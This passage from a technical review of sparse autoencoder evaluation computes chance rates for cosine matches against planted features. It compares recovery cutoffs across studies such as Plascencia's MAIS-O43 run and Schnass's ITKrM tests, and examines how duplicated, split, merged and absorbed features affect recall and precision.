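Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistics software computes. It appears because drawing n independent normal numbers and dividing them by the length of the vector they form gives a random direction. The squared cosine with f is then the square of one number divided by the sum of all n squares, which follows a beta distribution. With signed cosines, only the cap around f counts, so p is half as large.

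At a cutoff of 0.9, the chance of a match in two dimensions is 29%. In three dimensions, the formula reduces to 1 − t, which gives 10%. The chance is 0.094% in eight dimensions and about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ in 64. Each added dimension multiplies the cap's share of the sphere by roughly the radius of the cap's rim, √(1 − t²), which is 0.44 at this cutoff.

A dictionary has M latents, so each feature gets M attempts. If the latents are independent random directions, the chance that at least one passes is

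chance rate = 1 − (1 − p)^M

This is also the average recall of random dictionaries, however the planted features are arranged. Only the latents need to be random, because the cap around f has the same size wherever f points.

### The chance rate in eight dimensions

Bal's experiment has eight dimensions, 128 latents and a cutoff of 0.90 on the absolute cosine, so the chance p that one random latent matches a given feature is 0.000943. The chance that all 128 miss is 0.999057¹²⁸, or 0.886, so the chance rate is 11.4%. A dictionary of random directions would be counted as recovering about 2.5 of the 22 surviving features on average.

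Two other calculations give the same value of p. In eight dimensions, the two caps' share of the sphere is the integral of sin⁶φ from 0 to the cutoff angle divided by the integral from 0 to 90 degrees, which is 0.000463/0.4909, or 0.00094. Also, if t is the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one in n dimensions, t√(n − 1)/√(1 − t²) follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At the cutoff this quantity is 5.46, and a two-sided table with seven degrees of freedom gives 0.00094.

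In a space this small, the chance rate is very sensitive to the cutoff. It is 1.1% at 0.95, 71% at 0.80 and 99% at 0.70. With signed cosines, the rate at 0.90 would be 5.9%, so Bal's use of absolute cosines nearly doubles it.

Bal's sweep covers eight settings, with three training runs each. Four settings use the standard L1 penalty on activations at increasing strengths λ, and four use the TopK rule. The table gives the average number of active latents per vector, the reconstruction loss and the recall at 0.90, with the spread over runs.

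| SAE | Active latents | Reconstruction loss | Recall at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.00309 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.00334 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.00515 | 0.27 ± 0.07 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.01427 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.00031 | 0.11 ± 0.06 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.00060 | 0.23 ± 0.07 |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.00166 | 0.53 ± 0.13 |
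| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.01064 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Random directions | – | – | 0.11 ± 0.07 |

Bal gives no chance rate, so we added the last row. Its spread is somewhat too small because we assumed that features match independently. Under absolute cosines, a feature and its near-opposite match together, and the toy network has several such pairs.

The two weakest scores, 0.11 and 0.15, are in the range that random directions would produce. Over three runs of 22 features, they correspond to 7 and 10 matches out of 66, where chance gives 7.5 on average. Random dictionaries would reach 10 or more about one time in five. They would reach 15 or more, which corresponds to the two scores of 0.23, less than 1% of the time, but chance alone would still supply about half of those 15 matches. Only the sparser settings score far above the chance rate.

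An SAE with recall at the chance level can still have learned to reconstruct the data. The TopK SAE that keeps 13 activations has the lowest reconstruction loss in the sweep, about 1/34 that of the SAE with perfect recall. This is probably because eight suitable latents can exactly reproduce any vector in eight dimensions. An SAE that may use 13 at once can therefore reconstruct the data with latents that point almost anywhere, and nothing in the loss draws them towards the planted features. Bal's own explanation is that latents interfere more with one another when more of them are active at once.

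Reconstruction and recall also diverge in the L1 SAEs because the penalty makes activations too small. Bal kept each SAE's choice of active latents fixed and re-optimised only their activations. For the L1 SAE at λ = 0.1, this removed 91% of the reconstruction error and raised activations by 22.5% on average. For the TopK SAE with k = 4, activations stayed the same on average. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so this shrinkage can't itself lower the L1 SAE's recall.

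In the later, deterministic re-run, the SAE that keeps 13 activations matched 18 of 22 features, which random directions would practically never do. The same configuration originally scored 0.11, which a random dictionary would also have scored. That figure is evidence about the three original training runs, but only weak evidence about SAEs with 13 active latents in general.

Chance also partly explains why two or three dropped features "matched" a latent in the re-run. At a rate of 11.4%, random directions would match two or more of the ten about a third of the time.

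### The chance rate in larger spaces

The formula gives very different results in the spaces that most other experiments use. The next table applies it to several of these spaces, using each experiment's sign convention for the cosine. The median best cosine is the value that a feature's nearest random latent exceeds half the time. The last column is the cutoff at which a feature has a 1% chance of an accidental match.

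| Experiment | Dimensions | Latents | Cosine | Median best cosine, random latents | Chance rate at 0.90 | Cutoff for a 1% chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bal | 8 | 128 | absolute | 0.83 | 11% | 0.95 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 20 | 50 | absolute | 0.53 | 0.0001% | 0.72 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | signed | 0.34 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 0.47 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | signed | 0.34 | negligible | 0.43 |
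| Chen and colleagues | 128 | 16,384 | absolute | 0.35 | negligible | 0.42 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 4,096 | absolute | 0.14 | negligible | 0.17 |

The last column gives the cutoff t at which the chance rate is 0.01, which requires p to be close to 0.01/M. This cutoff depends much less on the number of latents than on the number of dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues have more than twelve times as many latents as Plascencia, but their cutoff is similar because their space has 36 more dimensions. In Plascencia's space, a random dictionary would need more than 10²³ latents for an even chance of matching a given feature at a cosine of 0.9.

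The same cosine can therefore mean different things in different settings. In Bal's setting, random directions reach a median best cosine of 0.83. In 64 dimensions, a random dictionary of that size would not normally reach even 0.5 for a given feature.

The chance level gives a baseline for results that look like failures. Plascencia's decoder columns started as random unit vectors, so the median best cosine was about 0.34 before training, against 0.47 to 0.73 afterwards. Training moved the dictionary towards the planted features at every setting, though only a small part of the way in the weakest one. Even there, about two of the 256 features per run had a latent at 0.90 or above, which chance can't explain. Random directions also would not have matched the 3 of 3,200 features that the BatchTopK SAE matched at 0.8 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, so its recall was above chance, though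 close to zero.

Chance rates also help in judging dictionaries whose columns must stay near a random start during training. One of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines on real language models, the Soft-Frozen Decoder, keeps every decoder column at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so each column can turn by at most 36.9 degrees. To reach a cosine of 0.9 with a feature, a column must start within 62.7 degrees of it, at a cosine of at least 0.46. The SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, and with that many uniformly random directions, the nearest one to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. The Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE scored almost as well for interpretability as a fully trained one, yet it can't match a direction chosen in advance to a cosine of 0.9, and typically can't exceed 0.67.

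That argument and the table are both based on directions drawn uniformly from the whole sphere. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so Korznikov and colleagues used two kinds of random start, one uniform and one with the same covariance as the model's activations. If the activations in a 64-dimensional space varied almost entirely along eight axes, covariance-matched random directions and the features would both lie near the space spanned by those axes, and the chance rate would be closer to the rate for eight dimensions.

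Bal's audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 small, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, gives a sign of such crowding. The audit's cutoff was a cosine of 0.5 between a latent and a concept direction estimated from example prompts. If directions were uniformly random, a single latent would pass with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁹, compared with about 10⁻³ for a cutoff of 0.9 in eight dimensions. But one latent was the nearest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, among them astronomy, cryptography and law, with cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. Uniformly random directions would not produce this pattern. Bal leaves open whether it comes from the SAE or from the way he estimated the concept directions. In either case, the formula understates the chance rate for real models. It suits planted-feature experiments with uniformly random features.

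### Sparse decoder columns and the opposite bias

Small spaces make matches too easy, but some architectures make them too hard, whatever the SAE has learned. The SAEs in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) save memory by fixing most entries of every decoder column at zero. Each column can be nonzero only at a random set of positions chosen before training. In the experiments on a small Pythia language model with 512-dimensional activations, a column had 7, 50 or 200 such positions.

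Suppose that a feature has all its 512 entries equal in size, so that each is 1/√512 apart from its sign, and that a column has s nonzero entries. The best the column can do is to copy the feature's signs at its own positions and spread its length equally over them. Its cosine with the feature is then

√(s/512)

The cosine can then be at most 0.12 for a column with 7 nonzero entries, 0.31 for one with 50 and 0.63 for one with 200. To reach 0.9, a column would need at least 415 nonzero entries out of 512. An SAE with sparser columns would have zero recall on such features at any of the usual cutoffs.

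Planted features drawn at random have unequal entries, which raises the achievable cosine a little because some columns happen to have their nonzero entries where a feature is largest. With 4,096 latents, as in Mendoza-Smith's SAEs, the best column for a typical random feature could reach a cosine of about 0.23, 0.4 and 0.7 for the three column types, all below 0.9. The limit would be different for planted features that themselves have few nonzero entries, but generators that draw directions uniformly from the sphere do not produce those.

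Mendoza-Smith compares the sparse-column SAE with an ordinary dense one instead of using planted features. Because of the bias, the main comparison uses firing patterns rather than cosines. The Jaccard overlap of two latents is the number of inputs on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. A latent counts as novel if its overlap with every latent of the dense SAE is below 0.1.

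This measure needs its own chance rate because rarely active latents overlap little with anything. Mendoza-Smith repeated the test with random sets of inputs, matched to how often each latent is active. At 7 entries per column, 85% of the real latents were novel, compared with 97% of the random sets. At 200 entries, the rates were 60% and 100%. Two dense SAEs that differed only in their random start gave 68%, so at 200 entries the sparse-column SAE was no further from the dense one than a second dense SAE would be. Judged by cosine, its columns would have looked different from the dense SAE's even where they were active on the same inputs.

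## How much the reported recovery rate changes with the cutoff

Raising the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers recall by the share of planted features whose best cosine lies between those values. If that share is large, the choice of cutoff can determine whether an experiment looks like a success or a failure.

### Where the best cosines lie

Suppose that in one dictionary, half of the planted features have a latent at a cosine of about 0.99, and the other half have nothing closer than a random direction, at about 0.35. Recall is then 50% at every cutoff from 0.60 to 0.95. In a second dictionary, the features' best cosines are normally distributed around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Recall is then 5% at a cutoff of 0.95, 50% at 0.90 and 95% at 0.85. Both dictionaries score 50% at 0.90, though the first has missed half of the features completely and the second has a moderate error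 on all of them.

Experiments can produce the two-humped pattern. *Dictionary learning* (Schnass, 2018) studies ITKrM, a signal-processing algorithm that alternates between choosing which learned atoms each signal uses and updating every atom from the signals that use it. In a small test with 48 planted atoms in 32 dimensions and two atoms in each signal, ITKrM recovered 46 atoms in four of ten random starts and 44 in the other six. The missing atoms came in pairs. For each pair, one learned atom pointed halfway between the two, and another duplicated an atom that the algorithm had already found.

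No two planted atoms in that test have an absolute cosine above 0.18, so a learned atom halfway between two of them has a cosine of 0.71 to 0.77 with each. The best cosines are therefore either close to 1 or in that range. Recall is 92% or 96% at any cutoff from about 0.80 up to the lowest cosine among the atoms that the algorithm did find. At a cutoff of 0.70 it is 100%, because each halfway atom then counts as a match for both planted atoms in its pair.

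The four-feature example has no such gap. Its features have best cosines of 1.00, 0.93, 0.85 and 0.71, so almost every change of cutoff changes the result:

| Cutoff | Features matched | Recall | Latents matched | Precision, many-to-one | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | f1 | 1/4 | d1 | 1/6 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | f1 | 1/4 | d1, d2 | 2/6 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | f1, f2 | 2/4 | d1, d2, d3 | 3/6 | 0.50 |
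| 0.80 | f1, f2, f3 | 3/4 | d1, d2, d3, d5 | 4/6 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | all four | 4/4 | all except d6 | 5/6 | 0.91 |

The same dictionary's F1 rises from 0.20 at a cutoff of 0.99 to 0.91 at a cutoff of 0.70. Lowering the cutoff from 0.99 to 0.95 adds only d2, the near-copy of f1, which doubles precision but does not change recall. Lowering it to 0.90 adds a reasonably good latent for f2. Lowering it to 0.80 adds d5, which is 32 degrees away from f3, and lowering it to 0.70 adds d4, the mixture of f3 and f4. Recall is 4/4 at 0.70, but half of that comes from one poor match and one mixture.

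A stricter cutoff can lower recall by varying amounts or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Recall at any cutoff is therefore an upper limit for stricter cutoffs and a lower limit for looser ones. Low recall is stronger evidence that a method fails when the cutoff is loose, and high recall is stronger evidence that it works when the cutoff is strict.

### Where the usual cutoffs come from

Signal-processing papers mostly use a cosine cutoff of 0.99. This cutoff goes back at least to the tests of K-SVD, a widely used dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006. In those tests, a planted atom counted as found if its absolute cosine with the nearest learned atom was above 0.99. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same cutoff in 2014.

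A cutoff of 0.99 allows a recovered unit vector to be up to 0.14 away from the planted one, so the tolerance is looser than the figure 0.01 suggests. Naumova and Schnass (2017) give this distance alongside their results in *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data*. They call the 0.99 cutoff a convention, as does Schnass in a 2018 paper, and neither paper gives a reason for it.

The cutoff has mattered little when these algorithms work well, because the atoms they learn are then very close to the planted ones. In Schnass's main set-up, with 192 random atoms in 128 dimensions, an improved version of ITKrM recovered every atom at a cutoff of 0.99. This version replaces near-duplicate atoms with candidates learned from what the current dictionary fails to reconstruct.

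She ran this version with the algorithm assuming four, six or eight atoms per signal. The signals themselves contained four, six or eight atoms, with an average of six. Full recovery took about 30 iterations when the algorithm assumed four atoms, about 65 when it assumed six and about 75 when it assumed eight. After 100 iterations, the largest error of any atom, averaged over the runs, was 0.039 with four assumed, 0.031 with six and 0.030 with eight. These errors all correspond to cosines above 0.999, so recall at a cutoff of 0.99 is 100% in all three cases and does not show that the fastest setting was less accurate. A cutoff of 0.9995 would have separated that setting from the other two.

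Naumova and Schnass tested recovery on signals with missing entries, a problem they took from glucose sensors that drop out for hours at a time. They counted a planted atom as recovered at a cutoff of 0.99. They also reported recovery at 0.90, because they considered atoms that met this lower cutoff potentially recoverable with more training signals or more iterations.

When about 60% of the entries were missing, the version of ITKrM that ignores the gaps failed at both cutoffs, so atoms that narrowly missed the stricter cutoff can't fully explain its low recovery rate. The version adapted to missing entries recovered more than 95% of the atoms in all but two of the cases tested. In the random dictionary that Naumova and Schnass used, the two closest atoms have an absolute cosine of 0.28. A learned atom halfway between two planted ones can therefore reach a cosine of at most 0.80 with either,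 so it counts as neither recovered nor potentially recoverable.

SAE researchers have not settled on one cutoff. Bal uses 0.90. Chen and colleagues derive theirs from the closest pair of planted features, so it is the only one of these cutoffs with a geometric justification.

Korznikov and colleagues give no reason for their cutoff of 0.8. In a survey of the field, Shi and colleagues take 0.8 to be the cutoff behind the 7–9% and 43% recovery rates as well. If Shi and colleagues are right, the same SAEs would score no higher than those percentages at 0.90 or 0.95, so the loose cutoff makes the finding of failure stronger.

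Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use no cutoff for their matching score. They pair latents with planted features one-to-one, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize total similarity, and report the mean absolute cosine of the pairs. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs in a later audit by Chanin had means from 0.56 to 0.79 on the same kind of generator.

The mean cosine gives little information about recall at a given cutoff. With a mean of 0.79, the share of pairs at 0.90 or above could be zero, if every pair had a cosine of 0.79, or as high as 88%, if that share had a cosine of exactly 0.90 and the rest had a cosine of zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published percentages don't measure the same recovery rate, since the studies use different generators, SAE architectures and ways of matching directions.

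### From about half to almost all between 0.99 and 0.98

Schnass also ran a version of ITKrM that doesn't need the number of planted atoms in advance. It adds promising candidates, merges pairs of learned atoms whose absolute cosine exceeds 0.7, and deletes atoms that too few signals use reliably. The tests again used 192 planted atoms in 128 dimensions. In the harder test, each signal contained 8, 10 or 12 of them.

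The deletion rule was critical. When the algorithm started from 512 random atoms and kept those with as few as 128 reliable observations, the final dictionary was about 1.5 times too large. Only about half of the planted atoms had a match at the 0.99 cutoff, but almost all of the others had a best cosine above 0.98.

Lowering the cutoff from 0.99 to 0.98 widens the allowed angle from 8.1 to 11.5 degrees and raises recall in this experiment from about 50% to nearly 100%. No planted atom is counted twice, because two learned atoms that both matched it at 0.98 would have a cosine of at least 0.92 with each other, and the algorithm would have merged them. With about 288 learned atoms, precision rises from roughly one third to two thirds, the highest value possible for a dictionary of that size.

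Schnass describes the effect of the surplus atoms as gentle, and explains how they make the correct atoms less accurate. When the algorithm selects a surplus atom for a signal in place of a correct one, the correct atom loses an observation, and the resulting error also enters the updates of the other atoms in that signal. The algorithm still finds the planted directions, but less precisely.

With a stricter deletion rule, some atoms ended up with a cosine similarity almost exactly at the 0.99 cutoff. The algorithm draws fresh signals in every iteration, so these atoms passed in one iteration and failed in the next, and the reported recovery rate fluctuated although the dictionary had barely changed. At a cutoff this strict, recall depends partly on the amount of training data.

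### The MAIS-O43 protocol and Plascencia's study

The fullest recent evidence on SAEs comes from a test whose cutoff was set before anyone ran it. The test comes from MAIS-O43, an open problem in MAIS, the research agenda on superposition that Lionel Levine published in 2026. The problem is to measure how often a trained SAE recovers a planted dictionary, merges its features or splits them. It specifies the generator, the loss, the optimizer and the definition of each outcome. The grid combines 11 values of the nesting fraction (the share of feature pairs in which one feature can be active only when the other is), five sparsity penalties and three dictionary widths, for a total of 165 settings. With 20 random starts per setting, the full experiment takes 3,300 training runs.

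The definition of recovery is strict, requiring each of the 256 features to have its own latent at a signed cosine of 0.95 or above. Plascencia preregistered this definition, taking 0.95 from the protocol without arguing for the value.

The protocol also requires 200,000 training updates, each using all 262,144 training vectors. A cell of 20 SAEs took more than ten hours, and Plascencia ran ten cells. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary. Across all 200, only 215 of a possible 51,200 features (0.42%) had a latent of their own at a cosine cutoff of 0.95.

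The paper also gives the number of features with a cosine of 0.90 or above. The table covers the six cells in which half of the feature pairs were nested. The 0.95 counts are calculated from shares, so rounding affects the small counts.

| Width M | Penalty λ | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or above | Features paired at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
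| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 9.2 |

In the best-aligned cell with 256 latents, about 23 features pass a cutoff of 0.90 and about one passes 0.95, so recall falls from 9% to 0.5%. The median feature's best cosine is about 0.73, so recall would be about 50% at that cutoff and somewhere between 9% and 50% at Korznikov and colleagues' cutoff of 0.8. With 512 latents, recall falls less steeply, from 13% at 0.90 to 3.6% at 0.95.

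The 0.95 column allows each latent to match only one feature, while the 0.90 column matches each feature to its best latent, so two features could share one. This difference can't explain the drop, because two features can share a latent at 0.90 only if their cosine with each other is at least 0.62, and the chance that any pair among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions is that close is below one in a thousand. When Plascencia trained the best-aligned cell for longer, both matching rules also gave about one recovered feature per run at 0.95.

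Comparisons between SAEs also depend on the cutoff. At a penalty of 0.001, doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents slightly more than doubles the number of features found at a cutoff of 0.90, but multiplies it by more than 20 at 0.95. Plascencia calls dictionary size the strongest lever in the study, and its effect is much larger at 0.95 than at 0.90.

Changing the cutoff can also reverse rankings. At a cutoff of 0.90, the best 256-latent cell has a one-to-one precision of 9%, against about 7% for the 512-latent cell. At 0.95, the 512-latent cell is ahead, with 1.8% against 0.5%. Ranking by median best cosine can also disagree with ranking by the number of recovered features. With 256 latents, a penalty of 0.01 gives a slightly higher median best cosine than a penalty of 0.001, but it recovers no features at 0.90, while the weaker penalty recovers about 15.

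The headline result, that no fit recovers every feature, holds at every cutoff in common use. To count a fit as a full recovery, the cutoff would have to be no higher than the lowest of its features' best cosines, which is below the median and therefore well below 0.75. Plascencia goes further and concludes that every learned atom stays away from every true feature. The study's own counts contradict this, since 44 of the 200 fits have at least one feature matched at a cutoff of 0.95.

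### Longer training and the grid of 3,300 fits

Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations for the poor alignment, both in the best-aligned cell. One was that the SAEs needed more training, but doubling the number of updates to 400,000 only changed the median best cosine from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features that met the 0.90 cutoff stayed at about 23.

The unusual optimizer might also have been responsible, since most people train SAEs on small random batches, not on the whole dataset at every step. With batches of 4,096 vectors, the median reached 0.739 and stayed there, in about one sixty-fourth of the time, but the number of features above 0.95 fell from about 1.3 per run to 0.25. That count is less stable than the median because it depends on a few features at the top of the distribution. Plascencia treats the two results as the same plateau, which is true only of the median.

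With the faster method, Plascencia trained all 3,300 fits in the grid in about 30 hours of GPU time and again found no full recovery. A third of the fits had only 128 latents for 256 features, so they could not have recovered every feature. In the best cell, which had 512 latents and no nested pairs, about 12 of the 256 features (4.6%) had their own latent at a cosine cutoff of 0.95. Plascencia does not count the grid as an answer to MAIS-O43 because its optimizer differs from the prescribed one.

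This is a single-author preprint, and all the fits share one random draw of the planted features. The 20 SAEs within a cell also share their training data, so they show how much the result varies with the starting weights but not with the planted features. Plascencia has published the code, the random seeds and many of the trained SAEs, so others could count the matches at any cutoff.

### The case for a strict cutoff and the case for a loose one

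The argument for a strict cutoff is that a loose one accepts latents that mix features. A latent that just passes at 0.90 can contain more than three times as much of a second planted feature as one that just passes at 0.99. This matters to anyone who plans to switch off a latent and attribute the result to one feature. A loose cutoff would also count as recovered many of the mixed latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in SAEs with too few active latents. In low-dimensional spaces, it also accepts accidental matches.

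A strict cutoff groups different kinds of failure together, which is the argument for a loose one. At 0.99, Schnass's oversized dictionary has a recall of about 50%, and the small ITKrM test with merged atoms has 92% or 96%. At 0.98, the oversized dictionary has the higher recall because it has a close match for nearly every planted atom, while the dictionary in the ITKrM test still lacks separate atoms for two or four of them. The 0.99 cutoff treats a latent three degrees beyond the limit the same as one pointing halfway between two features.

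A loose cutoff doesn't show whether a near miss would have become a match. Naumova and Schnass interpret a cosine of 0.90 as a sign that an atom could be recovered with more data or more iterations. This is reasonable for ITKrM, which Schnass reports still converges to the planted dictionary when random errors have reduced each starting atom's cosine with its target to about 0.24. But when Plascencia's SAEs were trained for twice as long, the counts at 0.90 and 0.95 stayed about the same, so longer training did not generally turn near misses between those cutoffs into matches.

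## Crediting duplicated, split and merged features

A cutoff settles which entries of the cosine table count as matches. It does not settle how to score a dictionary whose latents and features fail to pair off. Trained dictionaries fail to pair off in four main ways:

- Duplication: two latents point in the same direction, so one feature has two matches.
- Splitting: several specialised latents share a feature, and each is active on only some of the data vectors that contain it.
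- Merging: one latent points along a mixture of two features, and neither has a latent of its own.
- Absorption: the latent for a specific feature also contains a more general feature, whose own latent stays inactive whenever the specific one is present.

Many-to-one and one-to-one counts can score the same dictionary differently in these cases, and in some of them both scores mislead.

### A duplicate and a merged latent in one dictionary

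In Schnass's test with 48 planted atoms, the missing atoms came in pairs, and for each pair the learned dictionary had one duplicate and one merged atom. To score this pattern, take m features and m latents. Latents d1 and d2 both equal f1, d3 is the sum of f2 and f3 scaled to length 1, and the other m − 3 latents each equal a different one of the remaining features.

At a cutoff of 0.9, f2 and f3 have no match because d3 has a cosine of only 0.71 to 0.77 with each, so recall is (m − 2)/m. Every latent except d3 has a match, so many-to-one precision is (m − 1)/m. One-to-one matching counts only one of the two copies of f1, which leaves m − 2 pairs and a precision of (m − 2)/m.

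At a cutoff of 0.70, d3 matches both f2 and f3. Every feature and every latent then has a match, so recall and many-to-one precision are both perfect, even though f2 and f3 have no separate latents and one latent is a duplicate. One-to-one matching can assign d3 to only one of its two features, so recall and precision are both (m − 1)/m, which is below 1 but higher than at 0.9.

With 48 atoms and one duplicate, these differences are a few percent, and they grow with the number of duplicates. Schnass also constructed starting dictionaries that make training go wrong, and one of them ended training with 16 atoms missing. If this experiment also used the 48-atom dictionary and produced eight duplicates and eight merged atoms, then at a cosine cutoff of 0.9, recall and one-to-one precision were both 0.67 and many-to-one precision was 0.83.

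### Why training stays there

For each signal, ITKrM selects the S atoms with the largest absolute inner products, where S is the sparsity setting. It then recomputes each atom as an average over the signals that selected it. Each signal contributes its projection onto the atom plus the residual, the part of the signal that the selected atoms together don't reproduce.

A signal that contains f2 but not f3 selects d3, because no other atom is close to f2. The contribution of d3 is about (f2 + f3)/2, and the residual is about (f2 − f3)/2. These add up to f2, so the signal pulls d3 towards f2. A signal that contains f3 but not f2 pulls d3 equally strongly towards f3. The two kinds of signal are equally common, so on average d3 stays halfway between f2 and f3.

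Each signal combines two of the 48 atoms, so only about one in 1,100 contains both f2 and f3. If the two have the same sign, d3 reproduces the signal exactly and the update reinforces d3. If they have opposite signs, the signal is at right angles to d3, so d3 is not selected.

The copies of f1 stay in place too. A signal that contains f1 often uses both copies, which leaves no room for another atom needed to reproduce it. The part of the signal that this atom would have reproduced is added to the updates of both copies, but its sign is positive about as often as negative, so it mostly cancels across signals. Schnass gives this as a proof sketch for noiseless signals, but the experiments, which included noise, ended in the same configurations.

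Replacing one of the copies with a new random atom helps only slowly. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to everything in the dictionary, so hardly any signals select it except those that contain f2 and f3 with opposite signs. In the 48-atom test, about 9 of the 20,000 signals in an iteration are of this kind. Schnass's improved version learns replacement atoms from the residuals, which are a much better source because most of the large ones point along f2 − f3. Once the dictionary contains both f2 + f3 and f2 − f3, any small imbalance between the two grows until each becomes one of the planted atoms.

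In the larger set-up with 192 planted atoms, plain ITKrM still missed about 1% of them after 100 iterations. This is about two atoms, the number that one duplicate and one merged atom would leave unrecovered. Random replacement reduced the share missed to about 0.1%, and replacement from residuals found every atom within 55 iterations.

SAE training has some protection against duplicates that ITKrM lacks. The update to each latent depends on x − x̂, the part of the data vector that the SAE has not reproduced. Chen and colleagues point out that once one latent reproduces a feature, x − x̂ no longer contains it, so training stops drawing other latents towards the same direction. Their recovery proof ignores this effect by treating the latents as independent, and it requires far more latents than their simulations, where at most three latents per feature were enough.

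The protection does not remove duplicates that have already formed. Under the standard loss, two identical latents with activations of 1 and 2 give the same reconstruction and penalty as one latent with an activation of 3. But in a TopK SAE, two active copies take up two of the k places, leaving one fewer for other latents.

### Specialised latents that share a feature

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes the usual form of splitting, in which a latent for "math" is replaced by latents for "algebra", "geometry" and so on as the SAE gets wider. The resulting score depends on the directions of the specialised latents.

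When a feature splits, the resulting latents may all point along the original feature and differ only in their encoders, so that one is active on some of the feature's occurrences and another on the rest. Their columns in the cosine table are then identical, so the table can't distinguish them from exact duplicates. Recall counts the feature once, many-to-one precision counts every latent as correct, and one-to-one precision counts only one. The two cases differ a lot in practice, because switching off one of two specialised latents removes the feature completely from some data vectors and leaves it untouched in others.

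Each specialised latent may instead include part of what distinguishes the cases where it is active. Suppose that a general feature p never occurs without one of four specific features c1 to c4, that the specific features never occur together, and that all five are at right angles and equally strong. Four latents along p + c1, p + c2, p + c3 and p + c4 reproduce every data vector exactly, with one active latent per vector. Each latent has a cosine of 0.71 with p and with its own specific feature. Recall is therefore 0/5 and many-to-one precision is 0/4 at a cosine cutoff of 0.9, but they rise to 5/5 and 4/4 at a cutoff of 0.70.

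Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built similar families into SynthSAEBench. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to trees in which a feature can have four children, and children of the same parent never occur together. Parents there can also occur without their children, so a latent for the parent is of some use to an SAE.

A parent feature that disappears at one SAE width may reappear at a larger one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an SAE with suitable sparsity and near-minimal loss recovers the most common features in its data. The recovered set grows with width, and a large enough SAE recovers both parents and children.

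They tested the idea with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. On hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest widths. In some cases, recovery of the parent fell as width increased, then rose again. These models have no planted features, so the result supports the theory only indirectly.

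Adding latents to a fixed dictionary can't lower recall, as noted earlier, but a wider SAE trained from scratch can lose a parent feature that a narrower one had found.

### Absorption

Suppose "animal" and "dog" are two features at right angles, each with strength 1, and "dog" occurs only when "animal" does. A dictionary with one latent for each feature activates both on a dog, with activations that add up to 2. If the dog latent instead points along animal + dog and the animal latent stays inactive on dogs, the dog latent alone reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so a penalty on activity favours the second, where the dog latent has absorbed the animal feature. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of set-up.

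Their experiment used four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and each of the others 5%. When all four were independent, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, latent 0 still pointed exactly along feature 0 but was inactive whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of feature 0's occurrences. Latent 1 became a mixture of the two features. Latents 2 and 3 were unaffected.

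In the animal and dog example, the dog latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each feature. At a cutoff of 0.9, "animal" counts as recovered, "dog" counts as missed, and the dog latent counts as a false positive. Recall and precision are both 1/2 under either one-to-one or many-to-one counting. At a cutoff of 0.70, both features and both latents count as matched, even under one-to-one counting. The animal latent is inactive on dogs, but this can't be detected by changing the cutoff or the counting rule.

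The cosine is 0.71 because "dog" and "animal" have equal strengths. If "dog" adds more than about twice as much length to the vector as "animal" does, the dog latent passes a cosine cutoff of 0.9 for "dog". The dictionary then has perfect precision and recall, even though the animal latent still fails to fire on dogs.

An example from a real language model suggests that the absorbed part can be much smaller. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words that start with S that is inactive on the word "short", where a separate "short" latent is active instead. The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, estimated with a linear classifier. But the "short" latent activates on that word about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. If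 the rest of the "short" latent pointed exactly along a true "short" feature at right angles to "starts with S", its cosine with that feature would be 0.993, which would pass even the 0.99 cutoff of the signal-processing papers.

### Merged latents for features that occur together

Two features can also merge without either being more general than the other. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) uses data with two sets of two features, like two shapes and two colours, where every vector contains one feature from each set. A small network compressed the data into two dimensions, with the two features of each set in opposite directions and the two sets at right angles. SAEs trained on the compressed data mostly learned the four combinations, each halfway between its two features.

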